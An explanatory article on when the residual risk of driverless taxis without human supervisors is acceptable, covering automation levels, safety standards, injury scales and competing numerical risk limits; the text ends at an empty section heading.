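# Driverless taxis without human supervision: when is the remaining risk acceptable?

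## What does it mean for a taxi to drive with no human supervisor?

A driverless taxi, or robotaxi, is a car that carries passengers for hire with no human driving it or watching the road in case it fails. Companies in the United States and China run commercial robotaxi services.

For the passenger, the ride is close to an ordinary taxi ride. The passenger orders a car through a phone app, and one arrives with nobody in the driver's seat. Tesla's Cybercab doesn't even have a steering wheel or pedals. The passenger gets in and starts the trip. During the ride, cameras measure the surroundings many times a second, as do radar and laser rangefinders on most makes. Software uses the measurements to identify lanes, signals, vehicles and people, predicts where the moving ones will go, and chooses a path and a speed. The car's computers turn those choices into steering and braking. If a plastic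 bag blows across the street, the software has a fraction of a second to decide whether to drive through it or stop, and no person checks the decision before the car acts on it. Remote staff can send advice when a car gets stuck, but the car still does the driving.

Engineers call the hardware and software that does all this an automated driving system, or ADS. In a driverless taxi, it performs the whole task of driving, and no human is expected to watch or take over. SAE International, an engineering body, publishes the scale of automation that the industry uses. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its own speed, but a person in the driver's seat watches the road throughout and corrects mistakes. A Level 3 system does the whole task under set conditions, and the person may look away but must take the wheel when the system signals. The standards count this as an ADS too, even though somebody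 must stay awake behind the wheel. A Level 4 system also drives only under set conditions, but nobody has to take over. If it cannot continue, it brings the car to a stable stop by itself (the "minimal risk condition"). Level 5 removes the conditions, so the car could go wherever a competent human could drive. Today's driverless taxis run at Level 4, the first level at which the driver's seat can be empty.

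The stated conditions make up the operational design domain (ODD): the places, roads, weather and speeds for which the developer built the system. An ODD can shrink quickly. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had opened freeways to its cars in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways after several drove into an active construction closure and another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere but kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*). Those test cars may carry the same software on the same road, but each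 has a supervisor, a human who watches the vehicle drive and is ready to intervene in time to prevent harm.

### Who runs driverless taxis, and how many

Waymo, the largest operator in the United States, said in November 2026 that it was giving more than half a million rides a week, all on surface streets since the freeway pause. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that it served 15 US cities in October and gave 15 million rides in 2025. State data provide a partial check on the company's own numbers. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. The cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger, so much of whatever risk they create falls on people who never ordered one.

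Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly wants five times as many by the end of 2027, according to Stumpf in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. With this many cars, even rare problems happen regularly. At half a million rides a week, a problem that occurs once in a million rides will happen about every two weeks. If rides grow in step with the fleet, it will happen about every three days.

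Tesla's Robotaxi service covers less distance than Waymo's cars, which drove about seven times as many miles a week nationally in October 2026, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). Tesla's totals are harder to interpret because the company began with employees on board and has removed them gradually. It announced 1 million unsupervised miles in early September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*) and 10 million "autonomous" miles on December 2. *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) notes that Tesla did not make clear whether the larger figure includes supervised driving. In Texas the two companies have registered similar numbers of cars. *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives 1,507 Teslas and 1,321 Waymos on the state's register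 of driverless vehicles in mid-November, but cautions that a registered car may not yet be carrying passengers.

Amazon's Zoox first carried passengers in its own purpose-built vehicle in Foster City, California, in February 2023, and now has an active service. In China the best-known service is Apollo Go, run by the search company Baidu. It recorded 899,000 rides in the second quarter of 2024, and by August it had 400 cars working in Wuhan with no staff on board. Those figures are more than two years old and are a poor guide to its size today.

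### Hazard, harm and residual risk

Safety engineers use a few everyday words in narrow senses. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) collects the definitions from the main automotive standards. In these standards, harm is essentially physical injury, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

When a taxi brakes hard for a shadow, the hazard is a collision from behind, and the harm might be an injured neck in the following car. The same braking on an empty street hurts nobody. Engineers therefore assess a hazard together with the situation in which it arises, and they call the combination a hazardous event.

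The developer can then reduce the risk by filtering shadows better, braking more gently or lowering speeds. The residual risk is what remains after all such measures. It is never zero, and the standards do not require it to be. They define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, so a taxi can be safe by this definition and still occasionally injure someone. Engineers also distinguish the risk in a single scene from the average risk that a technology brings to society, such as its rate of fatal crashes. A fleet with a low average risk may still handle one kind of scene badly.

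For cars up to Level 2, nobody had to state explicitly how much residual risk is reasonable. Salem and colleagues argue that as long as the driver could overrule the system, a human driver's abilities served as the benchmark for accepted risk. That benchmark no longer works at Level 3 and above, and they find neither a specified level of reasonable risk nor a common view of which measures would achieve it. The driver's absence also affects hazard ratings under ISO 26262, the standard for failures of a car's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, by how often the situation arises, and by whether the driver or somebody else involved could keep control. Without a driver, the rating for control can depend only on the other people involved.

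### Known and unknown scenarios

A second standard, ISO 21448, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which means whether a system that works without faults, exactly as its developers built it, is good enough for the road. It classifies the scenarios a car may meet by whether the developers know of them and whether the car's behaviour in them is hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
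|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A red light at an ordinary crossing, which the developers have tested thousands of times | A construction closure on a freeway, which the cars sometimes enter |
| **Unknown** | A carnival float that nobody tested; the software treats it as a slow truck and the car follows at a distance | A polished tanker whose reflection the software takes for open road |

Strictly speaking, the tanker scenario is no longer unknown, because someone has written it down. Nobody can list the unknown hazardous scenarios, and they matter most for a car with no supervisor.

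Under the standard, engineers reduce both the known and the unknown hazardous scenarios until the residual risk meets a criterion set beforehand. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. Engineers look for insufficiencies, which are weaknesses in the design or its implementation, and for the triggering conditions that expose them. For example, a camera that works poorly in glare has an insufficiency, and a low sun is the triggering condition. For known scenarios, they test the sensors, the planning software and the whole vehicle directly. They search for unknown scenarios mostly by driving, through exploratory trips on real roads and long-term fleet tests. After release, the manufacturer keeps monitoring the cars, partly to check whether its estimate of the residual risk was right.

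However, a scenario can remain hazardous for months after a company identifies it. In May 2026, Waymo's cars had trouble with freeway construction zones, so the company paused its freeway service, made corrections, and gradually resumed rides from late July. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that by November the Department of Motor Vehicles was citing "recurring incursions" into such zones.

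### Three kinds of unexpected event

An unexpected event is a situation or failure that the developers did not foresee, or foresaw but did not prepare the system to handle. Such events arise in three ways, and developers can offer different evidence about each.

A component may break, for example when a sensor stops working, a computer restarts, or a brake actuator sticks. This problem, which ISO 26262 covers, is the most familiar of the three because engineers can measure how often parts fail and add backups for critical ones.

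The system can also misread a scene when every component works. This is probably what happened at the construction closures. The published accounts contain no evidence of a broken part, and closed lanes are common. Developers can replay the recorded drive, change the software and test it again on the same scene, but a correction may not work at the next closure, as the months after May showed.

The third possibility is that something new happens on the road. In October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, who ended up in the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi also hit the pedestrian. Its software mistook the impact for a side collision, and the car moved on towards the edge of the road with the pedestrian underneath. The case also shows that the kinds of failure can overlap, because a misreading made a very unusual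 event worse. A developer has no failure rate for events like this and, before the first one happens, no recording to replay.

### The argument for doing without a supervisor

The case for letting such a taxi carry the public runs as follows.

1. Injury is what matters for public safety.
2. The taxi's failures stay below an injury threshold, meaning a limit on how badly they may hurt anyone or on how often they may injure people.
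3. The operator can show this in advance.
4. A human supervisor would add little.
5. So the taxi is acceptable without a supervisor.

The standards define harm as physical injury, which favours premise 1 from the outset. Salem and colleagues note that some stakeholders would also count property damage. The premise would be false if a failure that injures nobody could still make a taxi unacceptable. California's regulator, for example, acted in November partly because of a construction-site incident that, according to Waymo, involved no injuries or collisions. The premise would also be false if it mattered who gets hurt as well as how many. For example, the taxis might injure fewer people overall but more child pedestrians.

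Premise 2 is false if the driverless fleets injure people more often, or more severely, than the limit allows. A fleet might also meet the limit on average but break it on one type of road. A limit on the harm from any single failure is far easier to break than a limit on how often people are hurt, because a single death can break it.

Premise 3 is separate from premise 2 because a taxi could satisfy premise 2 without anyone being able to know it. Premise 3 would be false if proving that a taxi satisfies premise 2 took more driving than a company can do before it opens to the public, or if the evidence stopped applying whenever the company changed the software or moved into a city with snow.

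Premise 4, which concerns human supervision, matters even if the taxi is already under the limit. One reason is that the limit is the most risk the public should have to accept, and an operator who could cheaply prevent further injuries might still owe that effort. The premise would be false if a person watching the road would prevent a substantial share of the remaining injuries, after subtracting those the person would cause by intervening wrongly when bored or startled.

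## What does it mean to keep failures below an injury threshold?

Keeping a taxi's failures below an injury threshold can mean two things. It can mean that no failure may ever cause an injury beyond a set severity, for example a broken bone. It can also mean that injuries of a set severity may happen, but only up to a certain rate per mile. The first limit applies to every failure and the second to an average, so a fleet can meet one without meeting the other.

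Suppose a company has 1,000 taxis that each drive 50,000 miles a year, for a total of 50 million miles. The taxis have 0.5 injury crashes per million miles, including 0.02 serious-injury crashes, in which the police record at least one incapacitating injury or death. Both rates are of the same order of magnitude as those Waymo publishes for its own cars. At these rates, the company would have 25 injury crashes a year, one of them serious.

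This fleet breaks a threshold of "no injuries" about every two weeks and a threshold of "no serious injuries" about once a year. It is well within a limit of 0.05 serious-injury crashes per million miles but exceeds a limit of 0.01, and these figures don't determine how low the limit should be.

A year without a serious crash is weak evidence for either promise. If serious crashes happen independently of each other, the invented fleet has a 37% chance of having none in a year and a 26% chance of having two or more. The company could easily have none in its first year and wrongly conclude that its cars never hurt anyone badly.

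A fleet can also meet the limit on average while being dangerous in some places. Suppose the taxis average 0.02 serious crashes per million miles, below the limit of 0.05, but half of those crashes happen in the 1% of miles driven past roadworks. The rate there is one per million miles, 50 times the fleet's average.

The same two ideas appear in software that plans a car's path. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) included a rule that minimises the total risk to everyone nearby and another that minimises the greatest possible harm. They discounted the second rule because it ignores how unlikely the worst case usually is.

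### Grading an injury

Both readings need a "set degree" of injury. Three scales are in common use, and different people apply them at different times.

| Scale | Who grades, and when | Grades |
|---|---|---|
| KABCO | Police officers, usually at the scene | K: killed; A: incapacitating injury; B: visible but lesser injury; C: possible injury; O: no apparent injury |
| Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS) | Trained coders, from medical records | 1: minor; 2: moderate; 3: serious; 4: severe; 5: critical; 6: maximal, currently untreatable |
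| ISO 26262 severity classes | Engineers, before any crash | S0: none; S1: light to moderate; S2: severe, survival probable; S3: survival uncertain, or fatal |

A crash in the invented fleet counts as a serious-injury crash if anyone involved, including people outside the taxi, is coded K (killed) or A (suspected serious injury). Waymo uses the same definition. A crash that kills four people counts once, so a limit on crashes is looser than the same limit on casualties.

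The AIS scores each injury separately, and a person's highest score is their Maximum AIS, or MAIS. Reed's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022) gives a MAIS of 3 or more (MAIS 3+) as the internationally accepted definition of a serious road injury. But *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025), from the Road Safety Foundation, a British charity, mentions life-changing leg injuries that score only 2 and "minor" neck injuries that score 1 but can have a long-term impact. A limit of "nothing above MAIS 2" could therefore still allow a taxi to leave someone with a permanent limp.

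The ISO classes, as worded in Automotive IQ's *Car safety*, describe harm that a failure could cause. The standard's examples draw on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), but Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* notes that engineers may use other medical scales. An injury threshold therefore needs a named scale as well as a number.

### From the speed of a crash to the chance of injury

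The most useful single quantity for estimating injuries from crashes that have not happened yet is delta-v, the change in a vehicle's or person's velocity during the collision. If a car at 40 mph hits the side of an identical stationary car, both end up moving at roughly 20 mph, so each has a delta-v of about 20 mph. If the same car hits a pedestrian, it hardly slows, and the pedestrian's delta-v is close to 40 mph.

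In a collision between two vehicles, the lighter one undergoes the larger change in velocity, or delta-v. When a moving vehicle hits a stationary one and they move on together, the struck vehicle's delta-v is the impact speed multiplied by the striking vehicle's share of the combined mass. If a 2,500 kg taxi hits a stationary 1,500 kg car at 40 mph, the car's delta-v is 25 mph and the taxi's is only 15 mph, so the people in the car are in more danger than the taxi's passengers.

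An injury risk curve converts the delta-v into a probability of injury. Researchers collect real crashes, note the delta-v and the injuries in each, and fit an S-shaped curve. For the US road-safety regulator, Wang (2022), in *MAIS(05/08) Injury Probability Curves as Functions of Delta V*, fitted this one for car occupants in all types of crash:

*Probability of MAIS 3+ = 1 / (1 + e^(6.954 − 0.1637 × D))*

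D is the delta-v in miles per hour. At 20 mph, the exponent is 6.954 − 3.274 = 3.68, and the probability is about 2.5%. At 30 mph, it is 11.5%. The companion curve for injury of any severity gives 56% at 20 mph, so a crash with that delta-v will probably injure a car occupant, but seldom seriously.

For pedestrians, the risk starts to climb at much lower speeds. *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024) studied 202 crashes in which the front of a vehicle hit someone aged 16 or over. By its formula, an average pedestrian from this group who is hit by an average vehicle at 20 mph has a 19% risk of a MAIS 3+ injury or death. That is nearly eight times the car occupant's risk at a delta-v of 20 mph. The pedestrian's risk reaches 10% at 15 mph and 50% at 30 mph.

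These numbers are less exact than they look. Wang's data come from crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing, and the curve for any injury gives a 20% risk even at a delta-v of zero, which can't be right for ordinary bumps. Other pedestrian studies in the Road Safety Foundation's review put the 10% point at 12 mph and at 18 mph. The risk also depends on the height of the vehicle's front end. At 35 mph, Monfort and Mueller estimate a 52% risk of serious injury at the median car's height and 90% at the median pickup truck's.

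The choice of injury scale can matter even more. For a rear-end crash with a delta-v of 15 km/h (about 9 mph), Wang's formula gives a MAIS 3+ risk of roughly 0.2%. *Proposed Speed Limits for the 2030 Motor Vehicle*, by Rizzi, Boström and colleagues, cites research that puts the risk of long-term whiplash symptoms at about 10% for the same delta-v. A threshold set at MAIS 3+ would therefore exclude almost all the injuries that occur when a taxi brakes for a shadow and the car behind runs into it.

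### What speed would rule out serious injury?

The severity reading is impractical because the curves show no speed below which nobody gets badly hurt. An S-shaped curve of this kind approaches zero without reaching it, and Monfort and Mueller's still gives about 2% at 5 km/h (3 mph), the lowest impact speed they included. That figure is uncertain, since serious injuries at such speeds are rare and the fit is weakest there. The Road Safety Foundation argues more simply that no vehicle speed brings the risk to zero, because a pedestrian who loses balance and falls can break a bone and suffer lasting nerve damage without touching a vehicle.

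For this reason, road-safety researchers usually call a speed safe if no more than 10% of collisions at that speed would kill or seriously injure someone. They chose 10% because there is little data below that level. On this basis, the Foundation recommends at most 10 mph around places such as schools and hospitals, and at most 20 mph elsewhere when cars mix with pedestrians or cyclists. A taxi could do useful work in a city centre at 20 mph.

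However, a 10% rule allows one serious injury in every ten collisions, so it doesn't cap severity, and it puts no limit on the number of collisions. In the invented fleet, 4% of injury crashes are serious. A fleet that crashed ten times as often with the same mix of severities would also have 4%, but it would have ten serious crashes a year instead of one.

Rizzi and colleagues took a much stricter position on pedestrians. They set the acceptable speed for hitting a pedestrian at zero, so the car must always be able to stop first. They concluded that it should go no faster than 5 to 7 km/h wherever pedestrians share the space or might step out from behind parked cars. It could travel at 40 km/h (25 mph) if its sensors had a clear view and nobody could reach its path within the next second or two. The seven road-safety experts reached these conclusions mostly by reasoning and consensus, without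 a new analysis of crash data.

Stopping distances explain the gap between those speeds. The group assumed that a car takes about half a second to reach full braking after detecting a person. If it brakes hard on a dry road, a car at 7 km/h then stops in just over a metre. At 40 km/h it needs about 13 metres, which is too far if a child appears from between two parked vans.

A limit of 7 km/h, a brisk walking pace, would make the vehicle nearly useless as a taxi. A three-mile ride would take more than 40 minutes. The hypothetical taxis could not complete their 50,000 miles a year, since that would take about 11,500 hours and a year has 8,760. Such a vehicle might still suit a pedestrian zone or a hospital campus, particularly for people who can't walk far.

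Driving slowly would not guarantee that failures stay below an injury threshold. Reed's classification of collisions for low-speed automated vehicles includes the example of a vehicle that gently hits a cyclist and causes a slight injury, which would breach a strict "no injury" threshold. Faster vehicles can also hit a slow taxi. If the taxi wrongly pulls out in front of an identical car doing 40 mph and is hit in the side, its passengers still experience a delta-v of about 20 mph. To keep failures below the threshold, the operator would have to keep the taxi away from fast traffic as well as limit its speed.

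A taxi limited to 40 km/h on streets with a clear view would still be useful, but that figure assumes that the car detects the pedestrian and brakes. The threshold is supposed to cover failures, and in a failure the car may do neither. The company can only estimate how rarely this will happen when someone is in the way, so it is promising a low rate of failures, not a limit on how badly they injure people. An operator therefore can't honestly guarantee that failures will stay below an injury threshold if the taxi travels at useful speeds in public. The threshold can still guide the design, for example through lower speeds past parked cars.

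### How ISO 26262 combines severity with frequency

ISO 26262 does not use the severity reading either, since it lets engineers leave a potentially fatal hazard in the design if they take enough care to control it. They grade each hazardous event for severity (S0 to S3), exposure (how often the situation arises, E0 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3). The combination determines an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D. Higher levels carry stricter requirements for developing and testing the parts concerned.

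Suppose a fault makes the steering pull towards the pavement on a city street. Engineers rate severity S3 because someone could die, and exposure E4 because the car is constantly on such streets. With a driver holding the wheel, they might rate controllability C2, which according to Electronic Design means that at least 90% of drivers or other road users can usually avoid the harm. That gives ASIL C. If nobody aboard can act and people outside have little chance to get away, the rating rises to C3 and the result to ASIL D.

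One step up the scale can reflect a large loss of protection. If drivers would have caught nine out of ten of these faults, removing the driver multiplies the resulting crashes by ten, unless the developer makes the faults ten times rarer or gives the car another way to correct them.

Engineers disagree about what should replace the driver in the controllability rating. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) argues that controllability will generally rise to C3 from Level 3 upwards, because the person in the car may be blind or may never have learned to drive. This is the cautious choice, but it gives driverless cars nearly the same rating in every case, so the rating becomes uninformative. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes to rate the system's own ability to fall back to a safe behaviour, together with how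 well people outside can predict what the car will do. This is more informative, but the fallback may fail for the same reason as the main system. For example, if one computer runs both and is flooded, the rating would include a fallback that no longer works.

*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) quotes the standard's definition of controllability, which covers the timely reactions of "the persons involved". That includes a pedestrian jumping back. But it would be odd to count people's agility in favor of the taxi that endangers them, and a person using a wheelchair may be unable to react that way.

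No class in this scheme is an injury threshold, and Salem and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 does not state how much risk reduction each ASIL must achieve. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the industry also tends to assess hazards one at a time, checking that none poses an unreasonable risk on its own. A rate threshold for the public has to apply to all hazards combined, because small risks can add up. Forty hazards that each cause 0.001 serious-injury crashes per million miles would together cause 0.04, twice the invented fleet's rate.

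### The same rate in a fleet a hundred times larger

Now let the invented company grow from 1,000 taxis to 100,000, with the same cars on the same kinds of road.

| | 1,000 taxis | 100,000 taxis |
|---|---|---|
| Miles a year | 50 million | 5 billion |
| Injury crashes a year | 25 | 2,500 |
| Serious-injury crashes a year | 1 | 100 |
| Serious-injury crashes per million miles | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Chance of a year with no serious-injury crash | 37% | Practically zero |

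Because the two fleets have the same crash rate, they both pass or both fail a rate threshold, even though the larger one has a serious crash about twice a week. Waymo recommends comparing rates because the number of crashes can rise as a fleet drives more, even while each mile becomes safer. Rates are the right measure of how well the cars drive. A passenger on a five-mile ride has about a one in ten million chance of being in a serious-injury crash in either fleet.

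For everyone else, it matters where the extra miles come from. If they replace trips by human drivers who crash more often, total injuries fall as the fleet grows. If they are new trips, or empty taxis driving to the next customer, the 100 serious crashes add to those that already happen. A pedestrian whose city goes from 1,000 taxis to 100,000 also encounters far more of them. To hold the total at one serious crash a year, the company would have to cut its rate to 0.0002 per million miles, or one per five billion miles. A rate threshold does not require that improvement, so a public that cares about the total would have to limit it separately.

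## How low must the remaining risk be?

A limit on how often driverless taxis may hurt people needs a number. Specialists in railway, nuclear and chemical safety have had to set such numbers for decades, and engineers now apply their rules to automated driving. Most of these rules limit deaths, not injuries, and express the limit as one person's risk of dying in a year.

NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, estimated about 1.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in the United States for 2024. At that rate, someone who travels 3,000 miles a year by car has a yearly risk of death of about 36 in a million. NHTSA's estimate for 2025 is lower, at about 1.1, which reduces the risk to about 33 in a million, or roughly 1 in 30,000.

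This calculation overstates the traveller's own risk because national deaths per vehicle mile include pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles, and a car often carries more than one person. *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2021) gives 0.28 deaths of car occupants per 100 million miles that an occupant travels, from US data for 2008 to 2017. At that rate, the traveller's own risk over 3,000 miles is about 8 in a million. The larger figure is the better measure of the harm that this driving does to everyone.

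### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers call this standard ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal explained the phrase in 1949, in a case against the National Coal Board. According to *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of removing it, and may stop reducing the risk only when that sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to it.

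The regulator later added upper and lower limits. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, or 1 in 1,000 for workers, as unacceptable whatever the benefits. Below 1 in a million, the risk is "broadly acceptable" and the regulator usually requires no further reduction unless a reasonable improvement is available. Between these limits, people may tolerate the risk for the sake of a benefit, provided the risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

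The traveller's risk of 33 in a million falls in the middle region. If all 3,000 miles were in robotaxis, the upper bound would allow 3.3 deaths per 100 million miles. That is three times the current human rate, so the upper bound is nearly useless as a test for taxis. HSE concedes that its upper limits "rarely bite", because it derived them from the activities that are hardest to control. The lower bound would allow 0.033 deaths per 100 million miles, 97% below the current human rate.

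Whether the remaining risk is acceptable therefore depends mostly on how costs are weighed against benefits. Suppose the invented fleet of 1,000 taxis kills one person every five years, and a better sensor would halve that for £400 per taxi a year. The company would pay £400,000 a year to prevent 0.1 deaths a year. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a guide for inspectors of chemical sites that HSE has since withdrawn, valued a prevented death at about £1.65 million in 2008. The yearly benefit is then £165,000, and the cost is 2.4 times as high. If the company had to spend only as much as the benefit was worth, it could refuse. But under the guide, it may have to spend more than that, by a factor that rises with the risk from 1 to a suggested maximum of 10. At a factor of 3, the company would have to fit the sensor, even without counting the injuries it prevents.

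So a taxi much safer than a human driver can fail this test because its maker left out a cheap improvement. The drawback is that someone has to list the possible improvements and estimate their costs, and the company knows far more about both than the regulator does.

HSE also calls its bounds "merely guidelines" and lets public concern override them. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Britain, which is below the lower bound. HSE still took firm action against landlords who skipped safety checks, because they put their tenants at greater risk. A taxi fleet with a low average risk could provoke the same response if it kept hitting children near schools.

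### At least as safe as the existing system

Under the French rule *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), or "overall at least as good", a new system must not carry more risk than an equivalent one already in use. *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving* (Junietz, Steininger and Winner, 2019) takes the rule from the European railway standard EN 50126, which also contains ALARP. Because the comparison is overall, a new train can be worse in one respect if it makes up for that in another.

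The result depends heavily on which existing system counts as equivalent. DGITM's *Safety validation of automated road transport systems* (2022), from the French transport ministry, gives death rates per kilometre for three candidates. Over 3,000 miles, these rates work out at 6 deaths in a million for motorway traffic, 28 for national roads, and 191 for urban buses and coaches outside the Paris region.

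The bus figure looks high because it counts every victim inside and outside the bus against the distance the bus travels, however many passengers it carries. But a company that chose buses as its reference would get a risk limit 34 times as high as if it chose motorways. The ministry proposed motorways as the reference for private cars and urban public transport for automated shuttles. It gave no rate for cars in towns, which are mostly what robotaxis replace.

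### Minimum endogenous mortality

EN 50126 contains a third rule, which needs no comparison with other vehicles. In rich countries, people are least likely to die at about age ten. Engineers call the death rate at that age the minimum endogenous mortality, and the rule allows any one technical system to add at most a twentieth of it. The fraction is small because people are exposed to many technical systems at once, and twenty systems at the limit would together double a ten-year-old's risk of dying.

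Using recent German mortality data, Junietz and colleagues put the limit at an annual risk of death of about 2.5 in a million. The risk from ordinary US driving is 13 times that limit, and still three times the limit if only occupant deaths are counted. A taxi that only matched human drivers would therefore exceed the limit. To meet it, the taxi would need a rate of about 0.083 deaths per 100 million miles, 92% below the human rate.

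The rule protects each person regardless of what the technology does for everyone else. But the limit is oddly based on the death rate of ten-year-olds, so it tightens for taxis if doctors save more of these children, even though nothing about taxis has changed.

Junietz and colleagues also argue for separate limits for users of automated cars and people outside them. For users on German motorways, they add the 2.5 in a million to the existing motorway risk, because users choose the car and benefit from it. This brings the total to 8.6 deaths in a million a year, about 40% more than the existing risk. For people outside, they allow only 0.25 in a million from the new kinds of accident that automation brings. This limit covers all automated cars together, so the permitted risk per car falls as the number of cars grows. They estimate that it becomes the stricter limit once Germany has about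 1.6 million automated cars.

Unlike a fixed rate per mile, this accounts for the growing fleet. However, the calculation deliberately leaves out the lives saved among outsiders when automated cars replace worse drivers. Junietz and colleagues expect the public to recognize that benefit only once the accident statistics are undeniable. They may be right, but public opinion is a poor reason to leave real benefits out of a safety limit.

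### Positive risk balance

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, trace this rule to a 2017 German government ethics commission. The commission found that licensing automated systems was unjustifiable unless they promised "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". This rule requires an improvement but sets no minimum, whereas the French rule accepts equal safety.

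Some researchers think that a small improvement over human drivers is enough. According to Andrew Miller's *Ten Times Safer* (Changing Lanes, 2026), the RAND Corporation found in a 2017 modelling study that releasing cars somewhat better than humans saves more lives over thirty years than waiting until they are 75% or 90% better. Junietz and colleagues would even tolerate cars that are at first less safe than human drivers. They point out that each new generation of airliners initially had more fatal accidents per flight than its predecessors, but had the fewest after five to ten years.

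The airliner comparison is weaker than it looks. Those planes had pilots who could take over, and the people most at risk had chosen to fly, whereas pedestrians haven't agreed to the risk from driverless taxis. Later safety gains are also only a forecast when the first taxis go into service. The case for accepting a small improvement in safety is stronger, but only if someone can measure an improvement that small.

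Comparing driverless taxis with human drivers is difficult because human crash rates vary so much. Koopman and Widen point out that the most dangerous type of road in Pennsylvania has about five times the death rate per mile of the safest type. Crash rates also depend on the car. A company might fit automatic emergency braking to a new car and then add self-driving software that drives worse than a person would in the same car. The driverless car could still be safer than the average human driver, whose car is about 12 years old and may lack automatic braking. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy".

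### How far apart the limits are

The table converts each limit into a death rate, assuming one person travels 3,000 miles a year in the taxis and bears the whole risk. The last column applies each rate to the hypothetical fleet of 100,000 taxis, which drives 5 billion miles a year.

| Rule or reference | Deaths per million people a year | Deaths per 100 million miles | Deaths a year in the large fleet |
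|---|---|---|---|
| HSE's upper bound | 100 | 3.3 | 167 |
| US driving in 2025; positive risk balance requires less | 33 | 1.1 | 55 |
| As safe as French national roads | 28 | 0.92 | 46 |
| As safe as French motorways | 5.6 | 0.19 | 9 |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | 2.5 | 0.083 | 4 |
| HSE's lower bound | 1 | 0.033 | 2 |

The highest limit is 100 times the lowest, partly because of the assumption about distance. Someone who rides 3,000 miles a year faces the same personal risk as someone who rides 300 miles in taxis ten times as deadly per mile. A company cannot control how far each customer rides, which is one reason to prefer limits per mile.

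Some engineers think even the bottom row is too high. Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2025*, the preview of a German safety conference, describes a proposal for "effectively no fleet incidents". It starts from the premise that all these rules allow some rate of deaths, which looks tiny for one user but adds up across a fleet. At a billionth of a death per hour of driving, for example, the 100,000 taxis would cause a death about every three years if they averaged 15 mph. The proposal's author finds such rates inconsistent with the record of mature safety-critical parts in cars. A taxi company could hardly promise to match that record, though, because a driverless taxi, unlike steering or brakes, has to predict what a cyclist will do.

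In *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, the engineering firm HORIBA MIRA and its partners advised the British government against setting a single numerical risk limit for all low-speed automated vehicles. Developers would instead argue that each vehicle is safe enough for the place where it operates, and could use ALARP, the French rule or positive risk balance to do so. This flexibility suits a technology that varies so much, but it also lets developers choose the least strict rule. A regulator could prevent that by fixing the rule and the reference system before seeing the results.

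### Which human driver?

Both the French rule and positive risk balance need a human driver for comparison. The average driver's crash rate, the obvious choice, includes crashes by people who are drunk, speeding or looking at a phone. Goodall notes that a taxi that crashes at this rate is safer than a drunk driver but less safe than a sober one.

He estimated how much less often drivers crash when they are sober, rested, attentive and cautious, using a study that recorded more than 3,500 American drivers over 30 million miles. Analysts had coded 905 crashes and 19,732 short samples of ordinary driving. Drivers met all four conditions in about 19% of the ordinary samples but 12% of the crashes. Such "model" driving therefore results in about a third fewer crashes per mile (13.5 per million miles, compared with 20.2).

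Nearly all of the difference comes from attention. Excluding only drunk drivers lowers the crash rate by half a percent. It would probably reduce deaths by much more, because the study counted bumps that did no damage, while drunk drivers are involved in about three in ten US road deaths. The one-third reduction is therefore a reasonable target for crashes in general but a poor guide to fatal ones. People can also do better than the model driver. Drivers with a child in the back seat had half the model driver's crash rate, although they may also have driven at safer times and on safer roads.

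The third standard is the "competent and careful" driver, which British law and UN vehicle rules have adopted. Miller objects to it because human driving killed more than 40,000 Americans in 2023. That is a good argument against using the average driver as the standard, but many of those deaths involved drivers who were neither competent nor careful. The more serious problem is that nobody has a crash rate for careful drivers. People applying the standard have to judge what such a driver would have done in each situation, and they can disagree.

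### A careful driver near a school

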